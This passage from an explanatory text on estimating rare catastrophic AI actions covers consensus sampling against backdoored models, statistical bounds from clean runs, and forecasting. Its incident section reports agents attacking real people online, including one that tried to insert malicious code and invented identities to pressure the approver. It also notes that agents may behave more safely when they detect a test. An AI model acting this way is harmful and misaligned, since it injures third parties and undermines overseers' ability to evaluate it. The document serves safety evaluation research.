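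The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. In each round, the probability of drawing a given output is the average of the probabilities that the k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. That can't exceed the average over the s safest models, whichever they are, so the probability over R rounds is at most R times that average.

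Suppose two models each propose the deletion command with probability 0.001 and a harmless command otherwise. Someone has tampered with a third model so that it proposes the deletion command with probability 0.9. Choosing a model at random and running what it proposes deletes the database about 30% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 5, consensus sampling guarantees that the probability of deletion is at most 0.005. The actual probability is about 0.0018, and the software abstains about 2% of the time.

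R has the same role here as 1/q has for a quantilizer, but the extra risk brings a different benefit. A quantilizer uses it to get a higher score, while consensus sampling uses it to get an answer more often. Consensus sampling doesn't look for the best output, and it will discard an excellent proposal that only one model would make. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because that model could be malicious.

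The software abstains less often when the safe models overlap more, meaning that they give more probability to the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance that it abstains is at most 0.9ᴿ in R rounds. That is at most 35% for 10 rounds and about 0.5% for 50, but using 50 rounds also raises the limit on risk to 50 times the safe models' average. Overlap is high when the models choose from a short list of commands. When they write long texts, it can be almost zero even if all the models are harmless, because there are many acceptable ways to write the same thing. The software then abstains nearly every time. When it abstains, an agent can follow Safe if Safe is still available.

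Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in 30 attempts at each setting. It abstained in 37% of attempts with one round and in none with four rounds.

The test was easy, and the paper calls it a sanity check. The two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The dishonest source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out. With these sources, the formula implies that the software should still abstain about 6% of the time after four rounds, so the absence of abstentions was probably partly luck. Seeing no failures in 30 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%, although the theory predicts a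 much lower one.

The guarantee offers little protection if the models share a flaw. Models from different companies often learn from similar data, and Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts can make many models misbehave. Their method protects better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models.

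Agents that act in many steps pose the same difficulty here as for quantilizers. If the software samples each of three steps separately with R = 5, a harmful sequence can become 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as likely as it is under the safe models. Sampling whole plans keeps the factor at 5, but the models are likely to overlap less on longer plans, so the agent will end up with no plan more often.

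## How can the probability of a rare catastrophic action be estimated?

An evaluator can measure a catastrophe rate of about 0.001 by running the agent several thousand times in a safe copy of its environment and counting the catastrophes. Measuring much lower rates this way would take too many runs, so she has to make the bad cases more common on purpose or extrapolate from near misses. Both methods rest on assumptions that are hard to check. The running example gives the probability as 0.001, but a real company would have to estimate it.

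### What clean runs prove

Suppose a company tests Sampler on 1,000 copies of a database and loses none of them. If each run independently has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability that n runs cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For Sampler's 1,000 runs this is about 0.37, so the company would lose no copies in more than a third of such tests.

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, the company needs so many clean runs that an agent with a rate of 0.001 would produce them only 5% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives

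n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

If n independent runs produce no catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate p is below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If one run ends in catastrophe, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no catastrophe, or about 4,700 with one.

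The 95% means that an agent with a rate of 0.001 would pass the test only one time in 20, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. A company that makes a trivial change after each failure and tests again will eventually get a pass, and with this agent the chance of a pass within 14 attempts is better than even.

Testing this way soon becomes impractical as the limit gets lower. Dividing a 1% limit among 1,000 uses allows a probability of 0.00001 per use, and confirming that takes about 300,000 runs without a catastrophic action. Confirming aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such an error.

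All these figures are valid only if the test conditions match those of actual use. This is easier to achieve for Sampler than for Gamble. Sampler draws the deletion command just as often on a healthy database as on any other, so the company can test it on any realistic copy. Gamble causes a catastrophe only when the database has the hidden fault, so it will pass any number of runs if the company builds its test databases from scratch and none of them has the fault. The company has to test Gamble on a representative sample of the databases it will meet. For either policy, the estimate will also be too low if some catastrophes go unnoticed or if the agent acts more safely when it recognizes a test.

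### Drawing the bad cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing suspicious cases more often than the agent would and then giving each of them less weight. Write p(x) for the probability that the agent takes action x, q(x) for the probability that the evaluator draws it in the test, and h(x) for 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 if not. The catastrophe rate is then the average, over the evaluator's draws, of

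h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Suppose an agent has a 0.01 probability of running a command that overwrites data, and one in ten of those commands destroys the database, so the true rate of destruction is 0.001. The evaluator knows how often the agent overwrites data, but she has to run a command on a copy of the database to learn whether it is destructive. She makes half of her test runs use overwriting commands, so each of those runs gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

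| 1,000 test runs | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions, on average | 1 | 50 |
| Weight of each deletion | 1 | 0.02 |
| Estimated rate, on average | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Standard error | 0.001 | 0.00014 |

Plain sampling would need about 53,000 runs to be this accurate.

The method works badly if the evaluator doesn't suspect some of the actions that are catastrophic. Suppose the agent also has a 0.0005 probability of choosing a command that destroys the database without overwriting anything, so the true rate is 0.0015. The evaluator draws these commands about half as often as the agent does. There is a 78% chance that none of them appears in her 1,000 runs, in which case her estimate is around 0.001. Each one that appears has a weight of 1.98 and adds about 0.002 to the estimate. Her estimates are therefore right on average, but most of them are too low.

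### Rare outputs of language models

An evaluator who can see a language model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of a single known string without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This is harder for a catastrophic action such as a deletion command, which a model could write in many ways and in many situations.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with a much simpler problem. They fed random strings of tokens to three small models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The models always output their top choice, so only the inputs were random. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion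 inputs of each kind, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare token. Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that favour the token and then reweights them to correct for that bias. Another method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it produces an output. It splits the activations from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,536 real cases into more than four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

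Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because importance sampling fails if the search finds no bad input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this failure is common. On the same models, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, particularly for the rarest tokens.

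Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million, although no step is rarer than one in ten. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered, and recombination scored better when they penalized underestimates heavily. An evaluator who fears a catastrophe may therefore reasonably prefer recombination, which tends to overestimate the probability.

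In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's random answer to a fixed request is harmful. To make harmful answers more common, they alter the model's activations, draw answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating a probability of around one in 10,000 took 500 samples.

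The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates. One of these was five in a trillion, for a request to the model Phi-4. An innocent rewording of the same request had an estimated probability of 0.0015, 300 million times as high. Even if the first figure is far off, testing one wording is clearly a poor way to predict the risk from others.

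The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on a second model to recognize harm. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from fairly small models, not on agents that take many steps. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also estimate the probabilities of whole texts, using a tiny model that writes children's stories. They describe such analysis of language models as still at an early stage.

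### Forecasting from a small test

A company may test a model on 1,000 requests and then receive millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict how bad the worst of the later requests will be. For each test request, the paper measures the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than sampling one answer per request, which will usually look harmless whether the probability is 1% or one in a billion.

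Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

1. Convert each request's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

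The straight line implies that −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is one half:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst | Probability p for the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 0.37 |

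The worst request in the test produces the bad behaviour about one time in 50, but a deployment with 100 times as many requests is forecast to include one that produces it more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with AI-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

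The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the ones that missed were off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. In another experiment, on whether models choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions, the average error in the worst probability was 0.05. The error rose to 0.14 for questions on which the test had found no probability above 0.5, which are the questions where the method is most needed.

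These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute, rather than the total probability of all harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers repeatedly, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if the requests change after release.

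*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecasts. The first is that the straight line continues as far as the deployment requires, which it doesn't for several common distributions, including the bell curve. The second is that the test includes the kinds of task that turn out worst. Suppose one task in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. If the test misses them, the line describes only the other tasks, and the forecast may be far too low. The paper also shows a case with natural prompts where the highest scores in deployment were above the fitted line.

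Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to predict the worst case among new requests and report good results. However, their deployment set was just over twice the size of their test set. Both sets came from a random split of rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the new requests closely resembled the old ones.

Another way to make a test resemble actual use is to give a new model real past conversations and count how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release, covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

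The researchers made the GPT-5.4 predictions before they saw the outcomes. A high correlation doesn't show that the predictions are the right size, because predictions that were all ten times too low would correlate just as well. The method was most useful for large changes. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat a no-change prediction in 8 of 11 categories, but for smaller changes it did so in only 3 of 9.

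### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a count of this kind in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. A 95% interval for the underlying rate contains every p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors:

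|0.082 − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/122).

This gives a range from 4.5% to 14.4%. But the runs used different models, and the combined rate describes none of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to its model Mythos 5. The same formula gives these intervals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval for the rate |
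|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The other five models averaged about nine runs each. Nine clean runs rule out only rates above about 28%, so they are little evidence that any one of these models is safe.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume independent runs, but one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The conditions also varied between runs, since a faulty prompt led some agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

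A count of runs also doesn't measure severity. AISI catalogued 19 actions in the ten runs. One was leaving public messages offering to collaborate with other agents. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. The person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the count would still have been 10 out of 122 if the code had gone into use.

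Suppose each of the ten runs caused 1 unit of harm. The average harm per run would be 10/122, or about 0.08 units. If one of them instead caused 1,000 units, the average would be about 8.3, a hundred times as much. The estimate would also be much less certain, because it would depend on a single event. The 95% interval for the rate of an event that happened once in 122 runs is 0.14% to 4.5%, so the expected harm from such events could be from 1.4 to 45 units per run.

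More runs would narrow the interval, but repeating an attack on real people is not acceptable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated versions of the evaluation instead. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in these too, and its reasoning often included invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. Since the targets really were simulated, the results are harder to apply to actual use. But the model also attacked frequently in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

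### Repeated runs in ordinary testing

Evaluators of AI agents increasingly run each task several times, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that published results still too often rest on a single run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how much variation a single run can miss. One agent, based on a Sonnet model, passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. The amount of variation was also hard to measure. The agent's results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks, but on 46% of the tasks in a separate set of runs that used 50 of them.

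A few runs per task can reveal this sort of unreliability but will probably miss a rare catastrophe. Five runs of Sampler have only a 0.5% chance of including a deletion. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used ten runs on each of 500 tasks. If none of those 5,000 runs contained a catastrophe, the average rate across the tasks would be below about 0.06%, but the rate on any one task could still be as high as 26%.

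Evaluators often report the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and the same formula can estimate the probability of at least one catastrophe. If c of N test runs end in catastrophe, the estimate given in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) becomes

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. The fraction is the share of all groups of k runs that contain no catastrophe. With one deletion in 1,000 runs, the estimated probability of at least one deletion in 100 uses is 10%, close to Sampler's true 9.5%.

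The formula is much less helpful when a test produces no catastrophes (c = 0), because the estimate is then 0 for every k. The standard error is also 0 if the evaluator calculates it from the observed rate, so 20 clean runs would seem to show that the agent is perfectly safe. The formula also can't estimate the risk over more uses than there were test runs. After a clean test, the bound of 3/n is more informative.

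### Always taking the most likely output

A company can remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most likely next token, but the agent can still take a catastrophic action. If the model's output for some request is a command to delete the database, the agent will delete it every time it gets that request.

Angell and colleagues compared the two settings on 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

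| Model | Single most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test that checks only the most likely answer therefore misses most of the requests that can go wrong under random sampling. But the table doesn't show that random sampling is more dangerous per use, because a request in the last column may lead to harm only once in 10,000 answers, while one in the middle column does so every time. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to every request would do less harm on average than one that always gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them.

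Under random sampling, each repetition of a request gives new information. If the output is fixed, 3,000 repetitions give no more information than a single run, so the evaluator has to vary the requests instead. The bound of 3/n still applies, but n is now the number of different requests drawn at random from those the agent will receive in use, and the rate is the share of requests that trigger a fault. Wu and Hilton estimated a rate of this type in their experiments. Since a slight rewording can change the probability of harm by a factor of millions, the evaluator should also vary the wording of each request.

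The fixed setting and random sampling also distribute harm differently, even when their average failure rates are the same. Suppose one request in 1,000 triggers a deletion under the fixed setting, while every request has a 0.001 chance of triggering one under random sampling. Under the fixed setting, a customer who sends the triggering request every morning loses the database every morning, and retrying doesn't help. But once an engineer has found that request, she can reproduce the failure and check that a repair works.

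These advantages depend on the output being fixed, and the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found at temperature zero suggests that it often isn't. Their measures also cover the path an agent takes, which matters because two runs can reach the same result even if only one includes a dangerous step. Their agents ran on commercial services, so the findings don't rule out repeatable behaviour on a system that a company controls completely. Before relying on a fixed output, a company should send the same requests many times, at busy and quiet hours, and compare every action the agent takes.
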